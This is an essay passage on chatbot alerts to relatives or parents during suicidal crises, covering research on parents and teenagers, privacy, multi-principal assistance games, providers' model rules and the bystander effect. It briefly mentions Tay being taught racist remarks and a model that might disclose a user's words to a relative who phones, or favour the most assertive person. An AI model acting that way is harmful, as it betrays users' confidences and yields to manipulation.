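Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, found more demand for transcripts. They showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Twenty parents wanted alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries, with some parents wanting more than one of these. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. Some imagined monitoring in less detail as their children grew up, so that a teenager could ask about something sensitive without fearing that a parent would read it. Most of the exchanges were about problems such as getting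 round a school's web filter or forgetting to turn off a stove, so the same parents might answer differently about a suicidal child.

Neither study asked young people what they wanted, but *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, 1,489 from forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents. Emotional support appeared as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts and 5% of the parents', while sexual content appeared as a risk in 6% of the teenagers' posts and 47% of the parents'.

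Berkane and colleagues attribute the difference to what a parent can notice. A parent can see hours of late-night use without reading the log, and explicit messages stand out to one who does read it, but a conversation in which a teenager vents about a fight with a friend looks like any other. They advise parents to talk with their children about their use of these systems rather than rely on monitoring.

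The posts support both sides of the argument about disclosure. Parents often miss the conversations in which a child asks for comfort, so an alert could reveal something they would never have found out. But a teenager may value those conversations because no parent is listening. The posts don't show what teenagers think of alerts, and people may post about whatever strikes them as unusual.

### When the overseer is the danger

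For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, and showed them invented messages from children in trouble with real chatbots' replies. Several practitioners objected when a chatbot simply referred the child to a parent. In a case about a family without enough food, one said that a parent's addiction might be the cause and that raising it with that parent could make things worse for the child. Another said that telling parents about a teenage pregnancy could be life-threatening in some communities. In at least one case, one practitioner endorsed the advice to talk to the mother and another called it potentially very dangerous.

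Cha and colleagues apply this to alerts. They mention Trusted Contact as a way to bring in human support, but warn that a guardian who monitors a user "could even be the perpetrator of harm". The warning applies more to linked parents than to trusted contacts, because adults choose their own contact, while teenagers can name only a parent or guardian. Still, a controlling husband could insist that his wife name him, and a boyfriend who was once a good choice may be the wrong person to alert after a break-up.

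The more an alert contains, the more harm it can do if it reaches the wrong person. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. One was in distress about being LGBTQ+, lived in a homophobic area and had not come out to family or friends. A summary that gave the reason for this person's distress would have outed them to their family, while a bare warning might have led to awkward questions.

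Reviewers could catch some of these cases, because they read the conversation before anyone sends an alert. If a girl writes that she wants to die because of what her father does to her, the reviewer shouldn't alert her father. The provider then needs someone else to contact, and Cha and colleagues suggest crisis lines and charities for young people that the provider has vetted. Review would protect only those who mention the abuse, though, and one practitioner observed that young people often play down what is happening to them.

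### Why people tell a chatbot what they hide from relatives

The accounts that Ajmani and colleagues collected help explain why people confide in chatbots. Of the respondents, 33% feared that other people would judge them, 32% had no professional, friend or relative available at the time, and 26% didn't want to be a burden. For 40%, the crisis began with a distressing event in a relationship, often with someone they would normally have turned to. One respondent wrote that their boyfriend was their only support and added, "It was him I was having problems with".

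These people were recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and most were satisfied with the chatbot, so they don't represent everyone who tries one. Only four said that active suicidal thoughts had led them to it. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey that included more people at risk, had similar results. Its respondents were 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and used AI for emotional support, and just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Their most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%), followed by fear of being judged or misunderstood (53%).

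Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Many of the others must have had someone but chose not to worry them. An alert causes the worry these users were trying to prevent.

That may still turn out well. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them, although those experiments didn't involve suicidal crises. The brother may think his sister would rather not know, then learn from her call that he was wrong. But he has some reason to worry about burdening her, since the carers described years of worry and poor sleep.

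Telling someone can also have practical consequences. In the same survey, 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, feared that their own hospital stay would leave him with nobody to look after him. An alert to a relative who might call an ambulance could raise the same fear.

### Would people confide less?

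No published study seems to have tested whether people tell a chatbot less once they know it may alert their family. The evidence that they would is indirect.

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three responses kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a connection to a human. The researchers calculated how much higher each person ranked the second group, on a scale where 0 is no preference and 3 is the strongest possible preference. The average was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those who had had them, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. So the people most likely to set off an alert had the weakest preference for being referred to someone else. But the question was hypothetical and didn't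 mention relatives, and people who dislike a response may not keep quiet to avoid it.

Other research shows people holding back when they worry about privacy. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people who used chatbots for mental health support deliberately disguised parts of their experience. Cha and colleagues cite an interview study that concluded that confidentiality concerns may deter adolescents from seeing a doctor.

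There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. According to *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), people in urgent need may put relief ahead of privacy, and several participants felt they had nowhere else to turn. Many users also don't know how little protection they have. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) notes that many believe health privacy law covers their chats, although it doesn't apply to most chatbot companies.

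A provider can't rely on that ignorance for long, and shouldn't want to. ChatGPT warns adult users before a reviewer reads a flagged conversation, so a user who has forgotten about the feature will remember it then. He may be frank the first time and guarded from then on. The loss of frankness is probably smaller among Trusted Contact users, who chose both the feature and the person, than among teenagers who accepted a link to a parent's account so they would be allowed to use ChatGPT.

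### How much candour can alerts afford to lose?

An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Out of 100 people at risk, 60 would confide in a chatbot that never alerts anyone. The chatbot makes 10% of them safer, so it helps six people. Now the provider introduces alerts. Contacts help 30% of those who still confide, and the chatbot helps 10% of the rest, so together they help 37%.

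If all 60 still confide, about 22 people get help instead of six, and if only 30 do, 11 get help. On these assumptions, nearly three-quarters of the 60 could stop confiding before alerts reduced the number of people who get help, because 37% of the remaining 16 is roughly six.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that contacts help 30% of those who confide, and nobody has measured the real figure. The example also leaves out contacts who make things worse, for instance by shouting at a suicidal teenager or telling others what they have learned. The table shows what happens if contacts help less often, or if they help 30% but also harm 10%.

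| What contacts do | Net benefit per 100 people who confide | How many of the original 60 must still confide |
|---|---|---|
| **Help 30%, harm nobody** | 37 | about 16 |
| **Help 5%, harm nobody** | 14.5 | about 41 |
| **Help 30%, harm 10%; one harm cancels one benefit** | 27 | about 22 |
| **Help 30%, harm 10%; one harm cancels two benefits** | 17 | about 35 |
| **Help 30%, harm 10%; one harm cancels three benefits** | 7 | about 86, so alerts always do worse |

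If contacts rarely help, alerts are worthwhile only if no more than about a third of the people who used to confide stop doing so. If one in ten contacts does serious harm, alerts may be a mistake even when nobody stops confiding. A provider therefore has at least as much reason to find out how often contacts do harm as how many users stop confiding.

The example also assumes that everyone is equally likely to stop confiding, which is probably wrong. If people with violent or contemptuous relatives are the first to stop, contacts will do less harm than the table suggests, but those people will lose the chatbot's help as well. If the people in the greatest danger stop first, which the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some reason to fear, simply counting people makes alerts look better than they are. Some users may also move to a chatbot that doesn't send alerts. They would still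 get whatever help a chatbot can give, provided the new one is as careful.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between levels of disclosure. Suppose contacts could help 40% of people if they saw a transcript, but only 30% if they received a bare warning. If the chatbot helps 10% of the rest in either case, the total helped would be 46% with transcripts and 37% with bare warnings. Transcripts would then be worth sending only if the prospect of them deterred fewer than about one in five of those who would still confide under bare warnings. It seems quite likely to deter more than that, since the user would have to imagine his sister reading every line. Adding the time of the conversation to the alert should make users hardly any less candid, so even a small improvement in how contacts respond would justify it.

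### Instructions written while well

Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality before a client tells them anything sensitive. Pendse and colleagues point out that people who turn to chatbots rarely get such an explanation. Many start with everyday tasks and only later, often in acute distress, begin to talk about their mental health. By then they may struggle to take in new information, so it is a bad time to explain who might hear about the conversation.

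Pendse and colleagues propose borrowing the *advance directive* from crisis care, a document in which someone sets out how they want to be treated in a future crisis. A user who opted in would describe the behaviour that tends to mean they are in trouble, the kind of help they prefer, and the people close to them. The chatbot could then use this information when it responds, for example by suggesting that the user talk to one of those people. The researchers haven't tested the proposal.

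The idea could also improve alerts. Trusted Contact already works like a very short advance directive, since the user names one person while things are calm, but it leaves out almost everything else that person might need. A user could decide in advance how much an alert should reveal and who must never receive one. He could also write a note for OpenAI to send with the alert, such as "Please ring, don't text. I'll say I'm fine, but come over anyway." His sister would then get the context she lacks, chosen by him, without anyone passing on his conversations.

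Such instructions can go out of date, for example after a divorce or a friend's move abroad, so the provider would need to ask every few months whether they still apply. A user may also write them under pressure from the person who wants to be named. The chatbot could reduce that risk by asking about pressure in private, though not if that person is reading over the user's shoulder. A long form would also put people off, and too few seem to know about Trusted Contact as it is. One optional question about what the contact should know if she gets an alert might provide much of the benefit.

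Teenagers could write instructions too. A 15-year-old might say that she would rather her mother asked her about it in the car than came into her room. Her parents would still get the alert, but they would have some idea of how to respond to it. Writing the instructions together would also give the family a reason to have the conversation that Berkane and colleagues recommend.

A chatbot can also leave it to the user to tell the overseer. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested turning to a friend or relative were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, whereas suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no such link. The survey data don't show whether the suggestion caused the contact. But if the brother is willing to send his sister a message that the chatbot helps him write, she learns what he wants her to know, and he has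 less reason to hide things from the chatbot next time.

### The overseer's own privacy

The sister also loses some privacy. Even if she has never used ChatGPT, OpenAI holds the contact details her brother supplied and records whether she accepted, declined or later left. These details are less sensitive than his conversations, but they show that she is close to someone who thought he might need this kind of help.

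In countries where a company must have a legal ground for using personal details, OpenAI relies on its *legitimate interests*. This ground in European data protection law allows a company to use someone's details without their consent if its reasons aren't outweighed by that person's rights. The interests OpenAI names are providing safety features and protecting people's lives and health. In exceptional cases, when there is a serious or imminent threat to someone's life or safety, it may also rely on *vital interests*. So the sister agrees to the role when she accepts the invitation, but OpenAI doesn't rely on that agreement as its legal ground for holding her details.

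Protecting life is a strong reason for OpenAI to hold the invited person's name and email address, and those are not much to ask for. Her means of objecting are weaker, because OpenAI says she can object by declining the invitation or removing herself, but by then it already has her details. It keeps them for as long as it needs them to run the feature, and sometimes longer for legal or security reasons or to prevent abuse.

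OpenAI uses the same legal ground when users import their address books to find people they know. It says it processes non-users' details for only seconds during these imports, which may limit their ability to exercise rights such as seeing or erasing the data. A trusted contact's details may stay on file for years, so those rights matter more to her.

More detailed alerts would create another privacy problem. People in a crisis talk about those around them, and the brother may have told ChatGPT about his sister's drinking or a friend's affair. If OpenAI sent transcripts instead of bare warnings, it would pass on other people's secrets without their consent.

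The invitation can be unwelcome. It contains the user's name and email address, and OpenAI sends it to whatever address the user enters. A woman who has blocked a former partner could therefore get an email that names him and asks her to look out for him. If she declines, he can't invite her again from that account, but OpenAI's page for contacts doesn't describe a way to refuse invitations in advance.

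## Whose wishes should the AI follow when user and overseer disagree?

A man who is thinking about suicide may not want ChatGPT to tell anyone, while his sister would want to know at once. Anyone designing an alert for family and friends has to decide whose wishes to follow. Researchers call this the *multi-principal problem*, where a *principal* is a person or body whose instructions or interests an AI system should serve. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, counts developers, the organisations that deploy an agent, operators and end users among the possible principals. It treats whose interests come first as a choice about values and governance, not a purely technical one.

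An AI that serves one person can settle any doubt by asking that person, but when it serves several independent people, none of them has final authority. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed set of rules for AI agents that work for different people, gives three ways to resolve a disagreement: the principals agree, they follow a rule they accepted beforehand, or they turn to an arbiter they both accept. Trusted Contact partly uses all three. The user and the contact both agree to take part, OpenAI publishes the grounds for an alert, and trained reviewers decide whether a conversation meets them. But neither the brother nor the sister chose the reviewers, and the phrase "a serious safety concern" leaves the reviewers a lot of discretion.

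### Instructions, information and consideration

An overseer's interests can matter without giving her a say in what the AI does, just as a taxi driver has to avoid hitting pedestrians even though only the passenger can tell the driver where to go. If she has *authority to instruct*, the AI or its provider should do what she asks. If she has only a *claim to consideration*, they should take the effects on her into account. Between these is a *claim to information*, which means that she should be told certain things, whether or not she can give orders.

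| | Authority to instruct | Claim to information | Claim to consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linked parent** | Over settings such as quiet hours, content filters and the alerts themselves | Alerts about serious danger | Yes |
| **Trusted contact** | None, though she can leave | Alerts about serious danger | Yes |
| **Worried relative with no role** | None | None | Yes |

Even the parent's authority is narrow. On *About our SID activities*, a European Union web page from Better Internet for Kids, OpenAI describes its parental controls as "helping parents tailor their teen's experience". This gives the parent a say in how the product behaves, but it doesn't make her a second user who can ask ChatGPT what her son said.

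An AI should consider the relatives who wrote to the Human Line Project about somebody's delusions, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions. Any of them could open their own ChatGPT account and ask for advice, and they would have a user's authority in that conversation. They would still have no authority over the conversation they are worried about.

These distinctions matter more when one system deals with several people at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that such a system may have more information than any of the people it serves, so it must select what to tell each of them. Without an explicit rule for conflicts, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively or has the most prominent role. In a family crisis, that would often be the frightened relative rather than the person who has gone quiet.

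Companies already sell AI agents that phone other people for a user, for example to dispute a bill. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) warns that models' habit of helping whoever they are talking to is exactly wrong in those calls. If a chatbot could one day phone the sister, she would ask what her brother had said, and a model with that habit might tell her.

### How an AI could learn what several people want

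The best-developed theory of the problem starts from *assistance games*. In an assistance game, a robot's only aim is to maximize a human's payoff, but it doesn't know at first what the human values and has to infer this from what the human does. If the brother deletes every message that ChatGPT drafts to his sister but sends the ones it drafts to an old friend, a system built this way would learn whom he is willing to tell.

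When a robot assists one person, they share the same goal, and the person gains by teaching the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to a robot that acts for several people with different preferences. The robot then needs a rule for combining their payoffs, such as maximising the sum (the *utilitarian* rule) or the payoff of whoever does worst (the *egalitarian* rule).

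Whichever rule the robot follows, people have a reason to mislead it about what they want, because each still cares about their own payoff. In a simulation on a small grid, Fickinger and colleagues calculated the best path for one of two people who were both teaching a robot by example. Behaving naturally worked best when the two had similar tastes, but when their tastes conflicted, the person did better by taking a path they would not otherwise have chosen.

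### Three actions and two people

Suppose the provider can do one of three things tonight. It can stay silent, so that the chatbot keeps talking with the brother without mentioning his sister. It can urge him to call her, or it can send her an alert. The table gives invented values for how much each sibling would like each action.

| | User | Contact | Sum | Sum if the contact counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
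| **Stay silent** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Urge him to call** | 6 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| **Send an alert** | 1 | 7 | 8 | 15 |

If the user and his sister count equally, urging wins. It also wins under the egalitarian rule, which goes by the score of the less satisfied person: 4 for urging, 1 for an alert and 0 for silence. If the sister counts double, the alert wins by one point. If the user can veto anything he likes less than silence, his veto rules out the alert whatever his sister thinks, and urging wins again. Silence loses under all of these rules because both of them prefer urging.

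Suppose the contact counts only once but claims to care twice as much as she does, reporting 0, 8 and 14. The sums become 5, 14 and 15, the same as if she had double weight. A system that sees only people's reports can't distinguish a sister who deserves extra weight from one who exaggerates. In this example, she gets her alert if she exaggerates by any factor above about 1.67. If her brother also doubles his numbers, urging wins again, which gives her a reason to exaggerate further.

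One remedy is to scale each person's values to the same total, as Fickinger and colleagues assume in part of their analysis. With a total of 1 each, urging scores 0.86, the alert 0.72 and silence 0.42. The sister no longer gains anything by doubling all her numbers. But she can still exaggerate by reporting 1 for the alert and 0 for the other two options, which raises the alert's score to 1.08 and lowers urging's to 0.50. If her brother does the same for urging, his favourite, the two options tie at 1 each, and their reports no longer show that she would have been fairly content with a phone call from him.

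Better scoring can't fix this in general. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* covers rules that pick one of three or more outcomes based on what people say they want. If people may have any preferences at all, then under any such rule either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by misstating what they want. Fickinger and colleagues prove a version for a robot that learns from people's examples. When people care little about the examples they give compared with what the robot does afterwards, the only rules that give everyone a best strategy regardless of what others do are those that allow just two outcomes or let one person choose.

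If the only choice is between an alert and no alert, neither the user nor the overseer can gain by voting for the outcome they like less. Adding a third option, urging the user to call, can make such a vote worthwhile, even though both people could accept that option.

A user veto is close to letting one person choose. In this example, the sister has no reason to exaggerate, because nothing she says can restore an alert the user has vetoed. But the veto may also block alerts on the very nights for which he agreed to them.

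Adding the two people's numbers also hides what the sister's 7 consists of. Some of it reflects her own interests, such as not wanting to learn of his death from the police, but most of it is probably her opinion of what is good for him, and he already has a stake in that. Her opinion is evidence, and how much it should count depends on how well she knows him and how clearly she is thinking tonight, not on how much she wants an alert. A sister who has seen him through two earlier crises may deserve more than equal weight, while a father who hasn't spoken to his son in a year may deserve much less.

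More overseers would make agreement harder. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks quickly as more people are involved, and describes alignment as a negotiation among them. For example, divorced parents who both received alerts might disagree about whether they wanted alerts.

### Making it costly to mislead

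Fickinger and colleagues propose that a robot learn from choices that have real consequences for the people who make them. In their "bandit apprentice" game, named after a row of slot machines, people first pull the levers and keep what they win. The robot watches, then pulls the lever it estimates is best for the group. Anyone who tries to mislead the robot by pulling a lever they don't like gives up their own winnings while doing so.

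In a sequel, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculate how much a person must lose by misleading the robot to make honesty their best choice. With whole-number values from 0 to 7, as in the example, a person who misleads the robot gives up at least 1 point on their own choice and can gain at most 7 from what the robot does later. Honesty is therefore always best if they care more than seven times as much about their own choice as about the robot's. Even a smaller weight on their own choice can reduce the incentive to mislead. In a vote among three people on three options, a third of possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote tactically. The share falls to a ninth if each voter also receives the option they vote for and values it as much as the group's result.

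The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from what people wrote to it. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had consequences for them.

Today's alerts differ from an assistance game. OpenAI doesn't ask a contact how much she wants to be alerted, so she has nothing to exaggerate. The user can understate his problems by using vaguer words to avoid an alert, but then the chatbot can't help him much because it has too little information about how bad they are.

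The theory would apply more directly if providers let overseers choose how sensitive the alerts should be. A mother who asks to hear about every ambiguous remark will have more interrupted evenings, so her choice would be credible evidence of how much she wants to know. But it wouldn't show whether the alerts are good for her daughter. A controlling husband would gladly accept the interruptions, while an exhausted mother might ask for fewer alerts even though she loves her daughter as much as any other mother does.

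The models also assume that people know what they want and that their wishes don't change. Someone in a suicidal crisis may want help and then be furious about it an hour later.

### What the providers' rules cover

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on whose instructions their models should follow. According to The Decoder, the principals in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) are the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators that build products on Claude, and the users. Anthropic asks Claude to trust them roughly in that order, though not as a strict ranking, and to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Claude should also care about the wellbeing of other people in a conversation, without acting as their representative.

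A user's sister is not one of Claude's principals unless the operator gives her a role. Claude should still take her into account, but her brother's instructions count for more than hers. The operator of a family app could presumably tell Claude to respect a parent's limits, and the parent's authority would then come from the operator.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec's five main values are now faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications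 within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Model Spec with the previous version and finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. That order doesn't include family members. In the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), text a user quotes has no authority of its own. If a user pastes in a message from his sister telling ChatGPT to make him ring her, ChatGPT should treat the message as information, not as an instruction, unless he asks it to do what she says.

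*Care* covers the sister because it includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. *Human agency*, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, fits urging him to call better than staying silent or sending an alert. Mowshowitz quotes another passage that addresses the argument for overriding him because he will be grateful later. Under that passage, GPT may help a user think about what he would want on reflection, but it should not treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

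In December 2025, OpenAI published additional principles for users under 18. It commits to "put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals", to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, to be transparent, and to treat teenagers without condescension but not as adults. None of these commitments gives a parent the right to direct the model. The commitment to trusted resources would let ChatGPT suggest an aunt or a school counsellor to a girl who can't talk to her mother, even though the alert can go only to a linked parent.

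A chatbot might not follow any of this in a given conversation. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) includes a similar warning about Claude.

More importantly, the Spec doesn't govern the alerts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model, not the whole product, and lists monitoring as a separate layer. ChatGPT's rules can direct it to urge the brother to call, but they don't determine whether his sister gets an alert. If he reads the warning and begs OpenAI not to write to her, OpenAI's help pages don't explain how much weight a reviewer should give his plea.

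*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) recommends human review when people demand opposite things from the same AI, and it recommends that the AI explain its reasons before acting against a user's expectations. OpenAI does something like both for adults. Review can catch mistakes and keep the model from making a decision it isn't fit to make, but the reviewer faces the same conflict and needs a rule for resolving it.

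### When the user takes back consent

A defender of Trusted Contact could reply that there is no conflict. The brother named his sister and ticked the consent box, so when OpenAI alerts her, it follows his own wishes.

That works as long as he still agrees. But suppose he was calm when he set the feature up in spring, and would have valued silence at 1, urging at 6 and an alert at 5. Adding his sister's values gives totals of 1, 10 and 12, so the alert wins, and his veto doesn't block it. Tonight his own values are 5, 6 and 1. ChatGPT warns him that OpenAI may notify his sister, and he opens the settings to remove her. His wishes in spring now conflict with his wishes tonight, and OpenAI can't use his consent to decide which to follow.

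There is a good case for following the wishes the man had in spring, when he was thinking clearly and made the arrangement for a night like this one. If a warning leads people to cancel, the feature will fail some of those who need it most.

But the man may know things tonight that he didn't know when he agreed to the arrangement. He and his sister may have fallen out, or she may have started drinking again. He also agreed to an arrangement he could end at any time and might have refused one he couldn't, so holding him to it tonight would mean enforcing terms he never accepted.

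The Model Spec doesn't settle the question. In the 2025 version, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source. That would favour the man tonight, but the rule covers messages to a model, not account settings. The warning against treating predictions as decisions doesn't help him much either, because he did decide to name his sister.

OpenAI could let users choose in advance how removing a contact should work. A user could ask, while well, that any removal take effect only after 12 hours, unless they report that the contact has become unsafe for them. Psychiatrists sometimes call this kind of arrangement a *Ulysses contract*, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. A user could lie about safety to stop the alert, but requiring proof would make it harder for people in danger to remove a contact. The delay would therefore hold only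 users who are reluctant to lie about someone they love, though that may still be a fair number. It might also put some people off the feature, so it should be optional, with immediate removal as the default.

Even when a user can remove his contact immediately, the contact gets a notice that she is no longer in the role. A sister who receives it at eleven at night may well guess why and ring him.

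### A teenager's agreement

Prior consent is a weaker argument for alerts to parents. A 14-year-old's mother may have made linking their accounts a condition of using ChatGPT, or of having a phone, and will be notified if her daughter later unlinks them. The daughter's agreement shows that she preferred the link to the alternative, which may have been no access to ChatGPT.

Alerting a teenage girl's parents may still be right even if she hasn't freely consented. Her life is at stake, she is still learning to judge such things, and her parents are responsible for her and have legal rights that a trusted contact lacks. But these reasons justify less than her free consent would. They support telling a parent about a serious danger, but not about everything the parent would like to know. They also carry less weight at 17 than at 13, and hardly any if she is afraid of the parent.

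Because her agreement counts for so little, she has a stronger claim than an adult to some influence over what happens. She appears to have less at present, because OpenAI's published steps for parent alerts don't include the advance warning that adults get. A warning has risks, since a frightened teenager might close the app or do something before her mother can reach her. OpenAI accepts those risks for adults, and for teenagers it could skip the warning when a reviewer thinks the danger is immediate. In other cases, it could give her an hour to tell her mother herself, and send the alert if she doesn't confirm that she has.

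## Do people do less when others are also watching?

OpenAI allows only one trusted contact per account, and that person may be asleep or abroad when an alert arrives. Alerting three people would make it more likely that someone is available. But people often hold back in an emergency when they know others could deal with it, because each feels less obliged to act. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. It could affect relatives who share an alert, and perhaps also a company that knows a relative is watching.

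### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 a man murdered a young woman called Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments and none had called the police. Many commentators concluded that city life had made people callous. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested a different explanation, that each witness had held back because others were watching too.

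Researchers had students at New York University sit alone in small rooms and talk over an intercom about the problems of college life. All the other voices were recordings. One was of a man who mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes the intercom cut him off. The students couldn't talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and stopped the experiment after six minutes.

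The main comparison involved 52 women. The last column is a calculation from their results.

| Listeners, as the student believed | Students tested | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports before the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only herself** | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| **Herself and one other** | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 85% |
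| **Herself and four others** | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but 38% of those who believed four others could hear it never did. Many of those who didn't report it had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students hadn't decided against helping but were still undecided about what to do.

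The last column shows the victim's chance of getting help from at least one listener, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each of *n* listeners helps independently with probability *p*. By the time the voice cut out, five listeners who were each less likely to help gave him about the same chance as one lone listener. But after 45 seconds, his chance was about 50% with a lone listener and practically zero with five. The groups were small (31% means four students), but the results suggest that diffusion of responsibility may delay help more than it reduces the chance of getting it.

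People also seem to be poor judges of whether the presence of others affects them. The students knew that others were listening, but said this had made no difference to what they did. A brother who sincerely promises he would never leave a call for his sister to handle may still do so.

### Clear danger and crowded streets

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined research from the 1960s to 2010 and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, and in some of these the presence of others did not reduce helping.

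The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an earlier experiment by Fischer that shows how large the difference can be. Participants witnessed a man becoming violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with someone else. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. The gap was probably smaller in the second case because people who can see serious danger spend less time wondering whether they have misunderstood.

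An alert about suicide concerns a grave danger, but it doesn't make clear whether the danger is real. In its sample alert, OpenAI says only that the conversation *may* be serious, and the company warns that its systems may have misread it. The intercom students had similar doubts. Of the 65 who filled in a checklist afterwards, 26 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 had thought it must be some sort of fake. Relatives who have already had a false alarm have even more reason to doubt an alert.

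Laboratory studies mostly measure whether one particular person helps, but someone in trouble wants to know whether anybody will. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined this using security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. The paper notes that later research has questioned the story of the 38 witnesses. In the footage, at least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10%.

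These findings are compatible with the intercom experiment. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people left it to others, but the victim needed only a few people to help. Philpot and colleagues also counted mild acts, such as a calming gesture, and included arguments that never became violent. They treated everyone except the two people in conflict as bystanders, so some of the helpers may have been friends. Older studies based on police files found less intervention, but Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) points out that such files omit fights that bystanders ended before anyone called the police.

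### The contact who is alone with the alert

A trusted contact is like the student who thought nobody else could hear. She has no other recipient to leave the call to, so she should be more likely to act. But if she doesn't, the chatbot user lacks the protection that people had on those streets, where 15 others might still step in.

The contact can't see her brother either. A passer-by can watch a fight getting worse or notice that somebody has already pulled the two men apart, but she has only a short message and perhaps an unanswered phone. The students also couldn't see what anyone else was doing, and merely believing that others were listening slowed them down. A contact could therefore fail to call because she wrongly assumes someone else has acted. She may suppose that her brother's wife already knows, or that a company with trained reviewers must have called an ambulance.

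In a 1968 experiment, all five students who believed the other listener was a medical student with emergency ward experience still reported the seizure. This suggests that the presence of experts may not matter much, but the sample was small and the students only had to walk down a corridor and tell someone. Darley and Latané distinguish reporting an emergency from dealing with it directly, which often takes skill, and a contact may have to do both.

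OpenAI's reassurance about a broader support network could also lead a contact to think that someone else is dealing with the situation. A provider could prevent this misunderstanding by stating in the alert who knows: "You are the only person we have told. We have not called emergency services." Some people would find this frightening, but it would still be better for them to learn it when the alert arrives than the next day.

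### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models the problem of leaving a task to others as a simple game. Suppose a man has *N* brothers and sisters, and they all receive an alert about him at the same moment. Each gains *U* if any of them calls him. Anyone who calls loses *K*, which is less than *U* and includes the effort, the awkwardness and the fear of what he might say. If nobody calls, they all get nothing.

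A sister who calls is sure to get *U* − *K*. If she doesn't call, she gets the full *U*, but only if at least one of the other *N* − 1 siblings calls. If each of them has probability *q* of not calling, the chance that none of them calls is *q*^(*N* − 1), so not calling is worth *U*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) to her on average.

In a *symmetric equilibrium*, all the siblings behave in the same way and none of them could do better by changing. If calling were worth more than not calling, they would all call, and each would then prefer to leave it to the rest. If it were worth less, nobody would call, and each would then want to. So the two must be worth the same:

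*U* − *K* = *U*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1))

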